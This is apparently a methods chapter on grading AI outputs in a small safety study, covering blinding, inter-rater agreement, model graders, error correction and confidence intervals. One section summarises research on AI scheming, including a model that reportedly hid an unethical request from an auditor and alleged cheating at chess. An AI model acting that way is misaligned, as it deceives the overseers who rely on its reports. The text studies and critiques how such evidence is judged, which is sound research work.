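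The trials with two assessors are more relevant to the investigator because they compare how people with and without knowledge of the treatment judge the same cases. The investigator needs to know whether someone who didn't know the version would have graded the same 80 conversations differently. Moustgaard and colleagues themselves recommend that researchers continue to use blinding.

### What carries over to grading AI outputs

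The arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no grade. The size of the bias is much less certain, because these trials involved patients rather than text from a language model. The investigator can't use a ratio of 0.64 or 0.71 from medicine to adjust the counts.

Bias might be smaller when people grade transcripts than when they assess patients. A patient who knows they are receiving the new treatment may describe its benefits enthusiastically to the assessor, whereas a transcript stays the same whoever reads it. The grader can also reread it.

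Other factors could make the bias larger. The investigator wrote the instructions being tested, and the rubric is new, whereas separate studies have measured how reliably people use many medical scales. A long conversation may also contain several borderline replies, and the decision on any one of them can change the grade for the whole conversation.

Researchers can test directly whether knowing the version affects the grades. They could give graders the same transcripts, randomly assign whether the version is shown or hidden, and compare the grades. This is easier than in medicine because transcripts are easy to copy, while examining a patient again takes time and the patient's condition may have changed.

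### Invested observers and the search for talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that AI safety researchers risk seeing what they expect to see. It compares research on *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers or users don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

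Attempts to teach apes sign language seemed very successful at first. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Francine Patterson, who taught a gorilla called Koko, described herself as Koko's mother. The researchers were attached to their animals and stood to become famous if the claims were true. They interpreted the signs themselves and recorded the most impressive ones, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

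The psychologist Herb Terrace initially hoped that a chimpanzee called Nim could learn language. He recorded and counted Nim's signs, and the recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right ones. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange, with no grammar. An invested observer can therefore find the truth, but Terrace needed a complete record and a systematic count to do so.

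Summerfield and colleagues see similar risks in research on scheming. Many researchers in the field sincerely worry about powerful AI, belong to a close community and may be inclined to read ambiguous behaviour as sinister. In one experiment, a model playing a company assistant wrote positive comments about the company's research when told to. When an auditor later asked about unethical requests, it didn't mention this one. The experimenters called this spontaneous deception, but the model may simply not have considered the request unethical. In another study, on cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, some of which could just have been bad.

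These are partly problems with rubrics, because a neutral grader using the same definition would have counted the same moves. The historical comparison makes motivated interpretation plausible but doesn't measure it. Summerfield and colleagues don't report an experiment in which blinded graders found less scheming. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely, and they praise some of the research for its careful controls.

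Summerfield and colleagues answer several likely objections, including that researchers should count any suspicious behaviour as evidence because scheming could be catastrophic. They reply that the importance of a risk shouldn't change how people assess the evidence, and that weak claims damage the credibility of the whole field. This seems right when researchers don't declare how strict they are being. But a team can reasonably choose a strict rule if it writes the rule down beforehand and applies it to every condition. The support assistant's plan does this by counting a conversation as unsafe whenever the grader can't decide, so readers know that the reported unsafe rate may be too high.

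Another objection is that apes' abilities stayed much the same, while AI systems are improving quickly. Summerfield and colleagues accept this and agree that researchers may sometimes need to publish before they have run every control. The objection weakens the comparison as a forecast of what AI systems will do, but a grader can misread a rapidly improving system just as easily.

The direction of the bias depends on what the grader hopes or fears. A researcher looking for dangerous behaviour may find too much of it, while someone testing their own safety improvement may find too little.

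Nim's trainers also influenced the behaviour itself, a mistake that no change in grading could fix. The same could happen when a tester plays the user, as the psychotherapists did with the virtual therapist, because the tester might steer the conversation towards the expected reply without noticing. It can't happen in the support assistant study, where real clients write the messages.

### When one rater is enough

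One rater is enough when the study measures that person's own impression. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) presents a ten-item questionnaire on how reliable a chatbot seems to its user. Users judge, for example, whether the chatbot presented false information confidently. In the test, 193 people each used two chatbots and filled in the questionnaire straight after each session, which gave 386 ratings.

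Only the users rated the sessions. A second rater would not have made the ratings more accurate, because an observer could report a different impression but couldn't correct the user's. Müller and colleagues checked whether each person's answers to related items fitted together. This *internal consistency* was 0.87, where 0.80 or more counts as good. It may be lower in ordinary use, because the participants were trying to provoke errors, which made their answers vary more.

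The support assistant's organisation could ask clients in the same way whether they felt the assistant had listened to them. One rating per conversation would be enough, as long as it came from the client. The investigator's guess about how the client felt would again be one person's judgement of someone else's experience. The organisation should also avoid telling clients that they are using a new and improved version, since this could change their impressions and distort the comparison.

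Clients' ratings can't replace grading for unsafe advice. As Müller and colleagues acknowledge, users can't report errors they don't notice, so a chatbot that is convincingly wrong will receive high scores.

One grader may also be enough when a dimension requires almost no judgement, such as whether a reply contains a telephone number. The grader can still make mistakes, but their hopes and interpretations can have little effect on the score. In Hróbjartsson and colleagues' review, the average ratio was 0.55 for the most subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. This is the expected pattern, although the difference could be due to chance. Of the support assistant's five dimensions, disclosure of personal data probably requires the least judgement, provided the rubric lists what counts as personal data. Unsafe advice, the primary dimension, requires much more.

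## Grading alone with safeguards: blinding, second graders and model graders

Several safeguards would have made the investigator's grades for the support assistant more trustworthy, and the organisation can still add some of them. The table lists them roughly in order of cost.

| Safeguard | Extra conversations to read | What it catches or prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the rubric and examples first | A few for practice | Rules that people read differently | Rules that are clear but wrong |
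| Hide the version and shuffle the conversations | None | Favouring a version, and standards that drift | Versions that the grader recognises by style |
| Regrade a sample after a delay | 20 | Inconsistent grading | Mistakes the grader makes every time |
| Have a second person grade a sample | 46 | One person's unusual reading of the rubric | Mistakes both people make |
| Use a model grader as a second reader | The disagreements, plus a check sample | Slips anywhere in the 80 conversations | Mistakes the model shares with the investigator |
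| Have two people grade everything and settle disagreements | 80, plus the disagreements | Most individual mistakes | Mistakes both people make |

### Start with the rubric

If the rubric is unclear, two careful people will disagree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-grading tasks from 14 political science studies. On one task, the three authors' chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.27. They then wrote a new rubric with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what counted, and guidance for mixed cases. When they regraded the same texts, their agreement rose to 0.64.

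Practice may explain part of the rise, since the human graders had seen the texts before and written the new rubric themselves. But most of the recent language models they tested, which had no memory of the first round, also agreed more closely with the human graders under the new rubric. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, found that more explicit rubrics made models from different companies agree more with each other.

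Before launch, a colleague could use the support assistant's rubric to grade ten invented conversations. Each disagreement with the investigator would show where the rubric needs another rule or example. But agreement doesn't prove that the rubric is right. If harmful advice followed by "but ask your doctor" were safe under the rubric, both graders could apply the rubric perfectly and miss the same harm.

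### Hiding the version from the grader

Blinding costs very little when the material is text:

1. A colleague copies every conversation into the same plain layout and removes the version name, the date and any technical details.
2. The colleague gives each conversation a random number and keeps the key that links numbers to versions.
3. The colleague shuffles the two versions together.
4. The investigator grades all 80 conversations and hands over the final grades before seeing the key.

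Formatting can also reveal which system wrote an answer. For the planned physician grading of medical answers, Gumus removes the formatting symbols but leaves the wording unchanged. Gumus also asks the physicians not to read the paper or its public files before they grade.

Blinding fails when the style of a reply reveals its source. Suppose the new instructions tell the assistant to end every health-related reply by offering to connect the client with a staff member. An investigator who wrote that instruction and grades the replies will recognise its effect immediately. A colleague can't hide the source by deleting the offer, because the investigator needs it to judge whether the assistant referred the client to a human.

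The best solution is to use a grader who has never read either set of instructions. They may notice two styles but won't know which one the organisation hopes will do better.

To check whether the blinding worked, the grader can guess which version produced each conversation after grading it. Random guessing would get about 40 of 80 right, and 50 or more only about 2% of the time. A high score may mean that the style was recognisable, but it may also mean that the grader assumed unsafe replies came from the old version. A grader who did this for the 14 flagged conversations and guessed at random for the other 66 would get 43 right on average.

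### Regrading a sample

After two weeks, the investigator could regrade 20 randomly chosen conversations without looking at the earlier grades. If several grades change, either the rubric is too vague or the investigator's standards have drifted.

If no grades change on the second pass, the investigator is consistent but may still be wrong, because someone who reads "approves an action" too narrowly will probably do so both times.

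The second grading should be blind because the first wasn't. If most of the grades that change belong to one version, knowing the version may have influenced the original grades. With only 20 conversations, this is a warning sign at most.

### Adding a second person

A second person can read just a sample of the conversations. Suppose a colleague receives 20 random conversations from each version, and the investigator flagged 8 of these 40 as unsafe. The colleague also receives the 6 other conversations that the investigator flagged. All 46 are blinded and shuffled, so the colleague can't tell which ones the investigator flagged.

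A colleague who grades a random sample of the conversations can find unsafe ones that the investigator missed, which would not be among the flagged conversations. Adding extra flagged conversations gives the colleague more chances to find false alarms.

The analysis has to allow for how the organisation chose the sample. Suppose the colleague agrees that 9 of the 14 flagged conversations are unsafe, and finds 2 more among the 32 the investigator had passed. Those 32 represent all 66 passed conversations, so the investigator probably missed about 4 in total. By the colleague's standards, the investigator caught about 9 of 13 unsafe conversations (69%). Counting only the 46 sampled conversations would give 9 of 11 (82%), which is too high because the sample includes every flagged conversation but only about half of the others.

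### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The 40 random conversations can also show how well the two graders agree:

| | Colleague: unsafe | Colleague: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Investigator: unsafe** | 5 | 3 |
| **Investigator: safe** | 2 | 30 |

The investigator and the colleague agreed on 35 of 40 conversations (87.5%). But they would often agree even if they graded at random, because both considered most conversations safe. The investigator flagged 20% and the colleague 17.5%. At those rates, both would flag 3.5% of conversations by chance (0.20 × 0.175) and both would pass 66% (0.80 × 0.825), so they would agree on 69.5%.

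*Cohen's kappa* is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the graders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.875 − 0.695) / (1 − 0.695) = 0.59

A rough standard error is √[0.875 × 0.125 / (40 × 0.305²)], or 0.17. This gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.93, so the graders' reliability could be anywhere from poor to excellent.

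Kappa also doesn't show whether the disagreements favour one version. Suppose the 3 conversations that only the investigator flagged came from the old version, the 2 that only the colleague flagged came from the new one, and the 5 that both flagged were 3 old and 2 new. The investigator would then have flagged 6 of 20 conversations from the old version and 2 of 20 from the new one, while the colleague would have flagged 3 and 4. The investigator would see a large improvement and the colleague a slight decline, but kappa would still be 0.59. The organisation therefore needs to compare the graders' counts for each version separately.

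#### Why high agreement can be misleading when harm is rare

In each row below, the graders disagree on five of 40 conversations. Only the number of unsafe conversations changes.

| Both unsafe | Only first grader | Only second grader | Both safe | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3 | 2 | 17 | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 | 87.5% | 0.59 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 34 | 87.5% | 0.22 |

In the last row, the graders flagged six conversations between them but agreed on only one. The high overall agreement comes almost entirely from conversations that were easy to pass. Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern in four tasks where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Their graders agreed on more than 85% of the texts, but chance-corrected agreement was below 0.45.

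A low kappa for a rare harm is also unstable. If the second grader in the last row had flagged one more of the conversations that the first grader flagged, kappa would have doubled to 0.44. Readers need all four counts to see how few cases kappa depends on.

Some researchers prefer *Gwet's AC1*, which estimates chance agreement differently and usually stays high when one category is rare. Gumus reports it alongside kappa. For the support assistant, the same grades that give a kappa of 0.59 would give an AC1 of 0.82. An investigator who chose between them after seeing both could make the grading look much more reliable, so the choice belongs in the registration.

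#### When to use Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa is designed for two graders who both put every case into one of a few categories. *Krippendorff's alpha* can handle more graders, missing grades and ordered scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can treat a disagreement between 4 and 5 as less serious than one between 1 and 5.

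Alpha is also 0.59 for the support assistant's 40 conversations. If a third person graded only some of the conversations, the investigator would need alpha because the number of grades per conversation would vary.

Cut-offs for acceptable agreement are conventions, and grades don't suddenly become trustworthy at any of them. On one popular scale, values above 0.41 are "moderate" and values above 0.61 are "substantial". Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide whether to deploy a system. The support assistant's 0.59 is "moderate" on the first scale and too low by the other two standards. Its interval includes every cut-off above but excludes 0.21, where "fair" agreement begins on the first scale.

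Poor agreement may mean that nobody has defined what the rubric is supposed to measure. Caban cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated chatbots' replies about mental health and agreed less than chance would predict (alpha −0.20). Lowering the cut-off for acceptable agreement would not have made those ratings more useful.

#### How often AI papers report agreement

Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Of these, 26 (47%) reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose papers to illustrate different practices, and five of them did no grading of their own, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole field.

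Caban coded all 55 papers alone, then had three language models from different companies code them too as a check. Alpha among the four coders was 0.834 on which agreement statistic each paper reported, a factual question, but only 0.536 on whether that statistic suited the study, which requires judgement. Caban concluded that the statistic was missing, unsuitable or incompletely reported in 80% of the papers, but the four coders' estimates ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. The count of 26 is more trustworthy because it depends on the factual question.

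The models also had to quote the passage supporting each answer, and 8–10% of their quotations could not be found in the papers. An answer can be correct even if its quotation is invented, but measuring agreement alone would not have revealed the missing quotations.

The check also shows that a model can be consistent across runs without agreeing closely with another grader. Qwen3 was 98% consistent on the factual question across five runs, but its alpha with Caban was only 0.75. Four of the surveyed papers had treated repeated runs of one model as separate graders.

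### A good example of independent double coding

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a writing tool meant to make distant risks feel more personal. To find out how many participants already had settled views on the topic, they used a language model to classify the participants' written comments. Two people then checked the model's classifications.

The two people first wrote a codebook together and practised on three sets of 20 comments, discussing their disagreements after each set. They then fixed the codebook and independently coded 200 new comments without seeing the model's answers. Only about 10% of comments showed a settled view, so a fully random sample would have contained too few of them. They therefore chose 100 of the 200 at random and another 100 that included many comments the model had flagged using a draft prompt.

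Kappa between the two people was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90) for all 200 comments. For the 100 chosen at random, it was 0.80, but the interval was much wider (0.56 to 0.96) because each person found only 9 to 13 settled views.

The model's kappa with the two people was 0.91 and 0.80 on the full sample, but 0.71 and 0.66 on the random half. The random half better reflects how the model performed on all the comments, because choosing cases by a model's labels can inflate its agreement with people. The model also agreed more closely with the person who had turned the codebook into its prompt.

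A small safety team could copy most of this procedure with fewer cases, though its intervals would be wider. It could still finalize the codebook first, keep practice cases out of the check and report the random sample separately.

### Using a language model as the second reader

A model grader can read all 80 conversations in minutes. A person then rereads the ones that the model and the investigator graded differently, without seeing either grade. The person should also read some that both graded the same, since both could be wrong.

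The investigator should first test a model grader on cases with obvious answers. Gumus gave one empty answers, which should have met none of the criteria. For 14 of the first 30 questions, it counted the empty answer as a refusal to help, so Gumus reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal. Gumus also ran every grader on a laptop, which would let an organisation keep its clients' conversations on its own computers.

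#### Do model graders agree with people?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who compared 13 models with three human graders on 100 texts from each of the 14 studies. On the seven tasks where the human graders agreed most, their average agreement with one another was 0.61, and 12 of the models had agreement with them of 0.47 to 0.64. On the seven harder tasks, the human graders' agreement with one another was only 0.28, and the same 12 models had agreement with them of 0.29 to 0.44.

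The models also tended to do worse on the texts that people found difficult. On the easier tasks, the models matched one person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, but only 66% of the time when they didn't. Many disagreements between a person and a model may therefore come from ambiguous texts or rules rather than model errors. But the human graders were not specialists in most of the topics and had no joint training, so the study did not compare the models with an expert team.

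Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, found much worse results when three models graded chatbots' answers to mental health questions. The average kappa between the models was 0.118. When they judged whether an answer suggested a laboratory test or a specialist, each pair agreed on at least 96% of the answers, but kappa was zero for two of the three pairs.

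The choice of grader could reverse a conclusion. One model's grades showed a chatbot recommending medical care more often when patients' messages lacked detail, while another model's grades of the same answers showed the opposite. Both differences were statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues used small, now outdated models, but this can't fully explain the difference between the studies. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, performed about as well as the larger models in Nakamura and colleagues' main comparison. Much of the low average came from another model, which returned "yes" for nearly every answer in two of the three categories. A model that works well with one rubric can fail with another, so each team has to test its grader on its own rubric.

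Studies should report agreement for each dimension, since an overall figure can hide a serious problem with one of them. In one comparison, Gumus's two main model graders agreed on 90% of 1,772 decisions, but one penalised 43% of the answers for citing an irrelevant source, while the other penalised only 1%. This criterion alone changed how some of the tested systems ranked.

#### Preference for related models

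Model graders can favor their own answers even when names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order and without names. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight models favored their own answers in this way, including some whose answers the others ranked low.

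Revealing the names slightly weakened the preference, by 0.09 positions. Removing them is still sensible, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias grades in both directions.

A model may rate its own answers higher because their style is familiar, or because it makes the same mistake when grading as when answering. The second possibility is more worrying for a safety study. For example, a model that wrongly classifies a drug combination as safe may recommend it in an answer and then approve that answer as a grader.

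The size of the preference varies. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found it in five of six graders, while the sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed almost none. Related models may also favour each other. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, found signs of favouritism in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models.

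The support assistant's organisation should therefore choose a grader from a different family than the model behind the assistant. Both versions of the assistant use the same underlying model, so a related grader might score both too highly. It could also distort the comparison if the new instructions made the replies less like the model's usual style.

#### Errors that several models share

Using several model graders reduces the influence of any one model, but they may all make the same mistake. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that models may agree because they had similar training, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

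In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model graders' ratings of how wordy other models were closely followed the length of the replies (a correlation of 0.87). Human ratings followed length much less closely (0.44). The model graders' ratings also matched what the tested models reported about themselves, while human ratings of the same replies did not. Adding more model graders would not have exposed either difference.

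A larger panel of model graders may not agree better with human graders. Caban cites a study in which one model grader had a kappa of 0.567 with human graders, while a panel of three models had 0.432. The two human graders had a kappa of 0.835 with each other.

If the support assistant's organisation can do only one check, the colleague's sample is the better choice. The model is a useful addition because it can find slips in the conversations that the colleague didn't read.

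### Grading everything twice

In full double grading, two people independently grade all 80 conversations and then settle their disagreements. If they agreed as often as the investigator and colleague did, they would have about ten disagreements to settle. They should calculate kappa before discussing them, because discussion will make their grades more similar.

A third person who doesn't know the version or who gave which grade can make the final decision, a step called *adjudication*. If the investigator made that decision instead, the second grader's independence would be largely wasted. The team should keep the original grades so readers can see how much adjudication changed the result.

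Some conversations may remain unclear even after discussion. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the rate twice, first counting every ambiguous case as negative and then as positive. If all five disagreements in the 40 double-graded conversations were truly ambiguous, the number of unsafe conversations would range from 5 (12.5%) to 10 (25%). Under the support assistant's plan, undecided conversations count as unsafe, so the main result would use the higher figure.

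### Correcting rates for known grader error

If the investigator knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it is possible to estimate the true unsafe rate. The formula reverses the calculation that turns a true rate into an observed one:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the support assistant's rates become:

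- old instructions: (0.25 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 26.7%
- new instructions: (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 6.7%

The correction increases the difference from 15 to 20 percentage points, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for an improvement, because the confidence interval also widens by at least a third. An interval that included zero before the correction will still include it.

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Recent work, including *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), applies it to model graders, but it works for human graders too.

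Correcting for a classifier's errors can change the measured rate very little. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security weaknesses in add-ons for AI agents, an automated classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons. A check of 200 cases gave a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. The corrected rate was 26.5%, because the missed weaknesses and false alarms almost cancelled out.

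#### Carrying the uncertainty through

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of *calibration cases*, for which the team has a trusted grade to compare with the grader's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

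[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate and n the number of conversations in the study. The grader's sensitivity and specificity are se and sp, and the calibration set contains m₁ truly unsafe and m₀ truly safe conversations.

Suppose the grader correctly flagged 16 of 20 unsafe calibration conversations and passed 38 of 40 safe ones. Lee and colleagues' interval, which adds an adjustment for small samples, gives these results:

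| Version | Observed rate and ordinary interval | Corrected rate and interval |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 25% (14% to 40%) | 26.7% (8% to 51%) |
| New instructions | 10% (4% to 23%) | 6.7% (0% to 26%) |

The corrected intervals are much wider than the ordinary ones.

Another way to include the uncertainty in the final interval is to simulate it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of comments from scientific reviewers were similar. The study recalculated its corrected rates 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new values for the model's sensitivity and specificity. It took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

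Calibration can require more human grading than a small study can manage. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the model grader had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points required about 200 calibration cases, even with unlimited conversations for the model to grade. They suggest starting with about ten harmful and ten safe cases, then adding more of whichever kind would narrow the interval most. For a rare harm, that will usually be safe cases, because false alarms affect the result more than misses.

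The 40 double-graded conversations are not enough for this purpose. The colleague considered only 7 of them unsafe, and the investigator had flagged 5 of those, a sensitivity of 71% with a confidence interval from about 36% to 92%. The colleague may also have made mistakes, so adjudicated grades would be a better standard.

#### When the correction fails

The calibration cases need to be as difficult as the real ones. If the investigator invents obviously dangerous replies, the grader will catch nearly all of them and its sensitivity will look too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends checking a random sample drawn the same way as the main data, and giving each case the same weight as in the main analysis.

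The formula also becomes unstable when the grader is so poor that its sensitivity and specificity add up to a number close to 1 (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If they add up to 1.1, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

It can't make a count of zero informative when the grader misses most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model grader that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in AI agents that handled transactions. In one part of the study the grader flagged nothing, which gave almost no information about the true rate. If the support assistant's grader had a sensitivity of 0.20 and the new version had disclosed personal data in four conversations, the grader would have had a 41% chance of missing all four.

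The most serious problem for a comparison is a grader whose errors differ between the versions. In the earlier example of a biased investigator, the two versions were equally safe, but the investigator reported rates of 25% and 10%. Correcting both rates using the same sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 would widen the false difference from 15 points to 20.

If the formula used the investigator's separate error rates for each version, it would correctly return 20% for both. But measuring these rates would take a set of calibration cases for each version, and a small study rarely has enough unsafe conversations for that. Blinding the grader before the first conversation takes much less work and removes one major cause of the difference in error rates.

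## Analysing a few dozen cases

The support assistant's investigator counted 10 unsafe conversations out of 40 under the old instructions and 4 out of 40 under the new ones, a difference of 15 percentage points. The registered plan requires a 95% confidence interval around that difference. Suppose it specifies Newcombe's method.

### The interval for 10 against 4

Newcombe's method starts with a separate interval for each version, using a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of conversations, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

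centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 14.2% to 40.2% for the old instructions and 4.0% to 23.1% for the new ones.

The next step combines the two intervals. The true difference would be smaller than 15 points if the old version's true rate were lower than observed and the new version's were higher. Both rates are unlikely to be at their limits at once, so the method doesn't simply add the two distances. It squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

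lower limit = 15 − √[(25 − 14.2)² + (23.1 − 10)²] ≈ −2

upper limit = 15 + √[(40.2 − 25)² + (10 − 4.0)²] ≈ +31

The data are therefore compatible with a fall in unsafe advice of 31 points, a rise of 2, or anything in between. Because the interval includes zero, the registered rules don't allow the investigator to claim a reduction. The interval also doesn't account for grading errors, and Liu and colleagues showed that changing the grader can reverse a statistically significant result.

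*Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* lists several free packages that calculate Newcombe's interval in R, a statistical programming language.

#### Why not use the textbook formula?

The best-known alternative, the *Wald interval*, assumes that random error in the difference follows a bell curve, and extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. For 10 against 4 it runs from −1.3 to +31.3, so the choice of interval hardly matters. It matters more when a count is close to zero. If the counts had been 4 and 0, the Wald interval would run from +0.7 to +19.3 and Newcombe's from −0.6 to +23.1, so only the Wald interval would exclude zero and allow the investigator to claim a reduction.

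When none of a version's 40 conversations is unsafe, the Wald formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the harm never happens.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, calculated how often different intervals contain the true difference. The Wald interval generally needed about 100 cases per group to come close to the intended 95%. Newcombe's interval performed acceptably from about 40 per group, even when both rates were near 0% or 100%, so the support assistant study is only just large enough.

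In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found the same weakness in simulated evaluations of language models. Even with 100 questions, bell-curve intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. For a single rate, they recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one.

Fagerland and colleagues also give a real example in which the choice of test determines whether the result is significant. In a trial of adrenaline for children in cardiac arrest, 7 of 34 children who received a standard second dose were alive after 24 hours, compared with 1 of 34 who received a high dose. One common test gives a p-value of 0.054 and another gives 0.028.

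#### Comparing the versions on the same prompts

Newcombe's method treats the two sets of conversations as unrelated, which is appropriate here because they come from different clients. A team that sends the same 40 test prompts to both versions has *paired* data and can learn more from the same counts. Suppose the 4 prompts that produced unsafe replies under the new instructions were all among the 10 that did so under the old ones. Six prompts then changed from unsafe to safe, and none changed the other way. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all six would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

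For this reason, Bowyer and colleagues recommend an analysis that uses the pairing. The gain depends on the two versions tending to fail on the same prompts. A fixed set of prompts also may not resemble what clients ask.

### How many conversations would have been enough?

Suppose the true rates are 25% and 10%. A standard formula estimates how many conversations each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting that difference:

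n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.25 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.90] / 0.15² ≈ 97

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. A slightly more exact formula gives 100. With only 40 per version, the study had about a 43% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size.

The required number of conversations rises quickly as the difference shrinks. To detect a fall from 20% to 10%, the organisation would need about 200 per version. It should base the next study's sample size on the smallest improvement it cares about, not on the 15 points it happened to observe.

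#### Why significant results from small studies are too large

A small study can reach significance only if the observed difference is large. If 4 of 40 conversations are unsafe under the new instructions, at least 11 of 40 must be unsafe under the old ones before Newcombe's interval excludes zero. That is a difference of 17.5 points. If the true difference is 15 points, a study with 4 unsafe conversations under the new instructions can find a significant improvement only if it overestimates the difference.

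The table shows what would happen if many organisations ran the same study and used the registered rule.

| True rates | Conversations per version | Studies that find a reduction | Average reduction those studies report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 10% (15 points) | 100 | about 80% | 17 points |
| 25% and 10% (15 points) | 40 | 43% | 22 points |
| 15% and 10% (5 points) | 40 | 9% | 18 points |

In the last row, the significant studies exaggerate the improvement more than threefold, although nobody has cheated or graded badly. The average over all the studies would be correct. The exaggeration appears when people look only at the significant ones, for example because the others stay unpublished. An organisation that adopts new instructions after a striking small study should expect a smaller improvement than the study reported.

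### No disclosures in 40 conversations

The investigator found no disclosure of personal data in the 40 conversations under the new instructions, but the true rate could still be well above zero. If the assistant discloses personal data in a share p of conversations, the chance that 40 independent conversations contain no disclosure is (1 − p)⁴⁰.

To find the upper limit, the investigator looks for the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

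(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%

If the true rate were higher than 7.2%, the chance of seeing at least one disclosure would have been more than 95%. The 7.2% limit is one-sided because a rate can't be below zero. A two-sided 95% interval would reach about 8.8%, so the report should state which one it uses.

The *rule of three* approximates the limit as 3/n for n clean cases. With 40 clean cases, taking logarithms gives 40 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/40, or 7.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the shortcut for samples above 30.

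The formula can also help with planning. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, apply it to a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also received a protective treatment and none lost their hearing, researchers could be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment was below 31%. That is enough to justify another study, but they warn against concluding from such small samples that a treatment is harmless. To rule out a disclosure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the organisation would need 299 support assistant conversations in a row without a disclosure.

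#### Measuring the evidence in a clean result

An upper limit shows which rates a clean result makes implausible. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much such a result should change someone's beliefs. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to make a model produce harmful replies.

Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one elevated and one acceptable, and calculates a *likelihood ratio*:

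likelihood ratio = chance of the result at the elevated rate / chance of the result at the acceptable rate

A ratio of 1 means the result doesn't help distinguish the two rates. A ratio below 1 favours the acceptable rate, and one above 1 favours the elevated rate. Kaur converts the ratio into *bits* by taking its base-2 logarithm and ignoring the sign. Each bit doubles the odds of the favoured rate over the other.

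In Kaur's main example, the elevated rate is 1%, the acceptable rate is half that, and a model answers 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench. If none of the answers is harmful, the ratio is:

(0.99 / 0.995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.073

This is 3.78 bits, or odds of nearly 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate for someone who began with even odds. If exactly one answer is harmful, the ratio is:

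2 × (0.99 / 0.995)⁵¹⁹ ≈ 0.146

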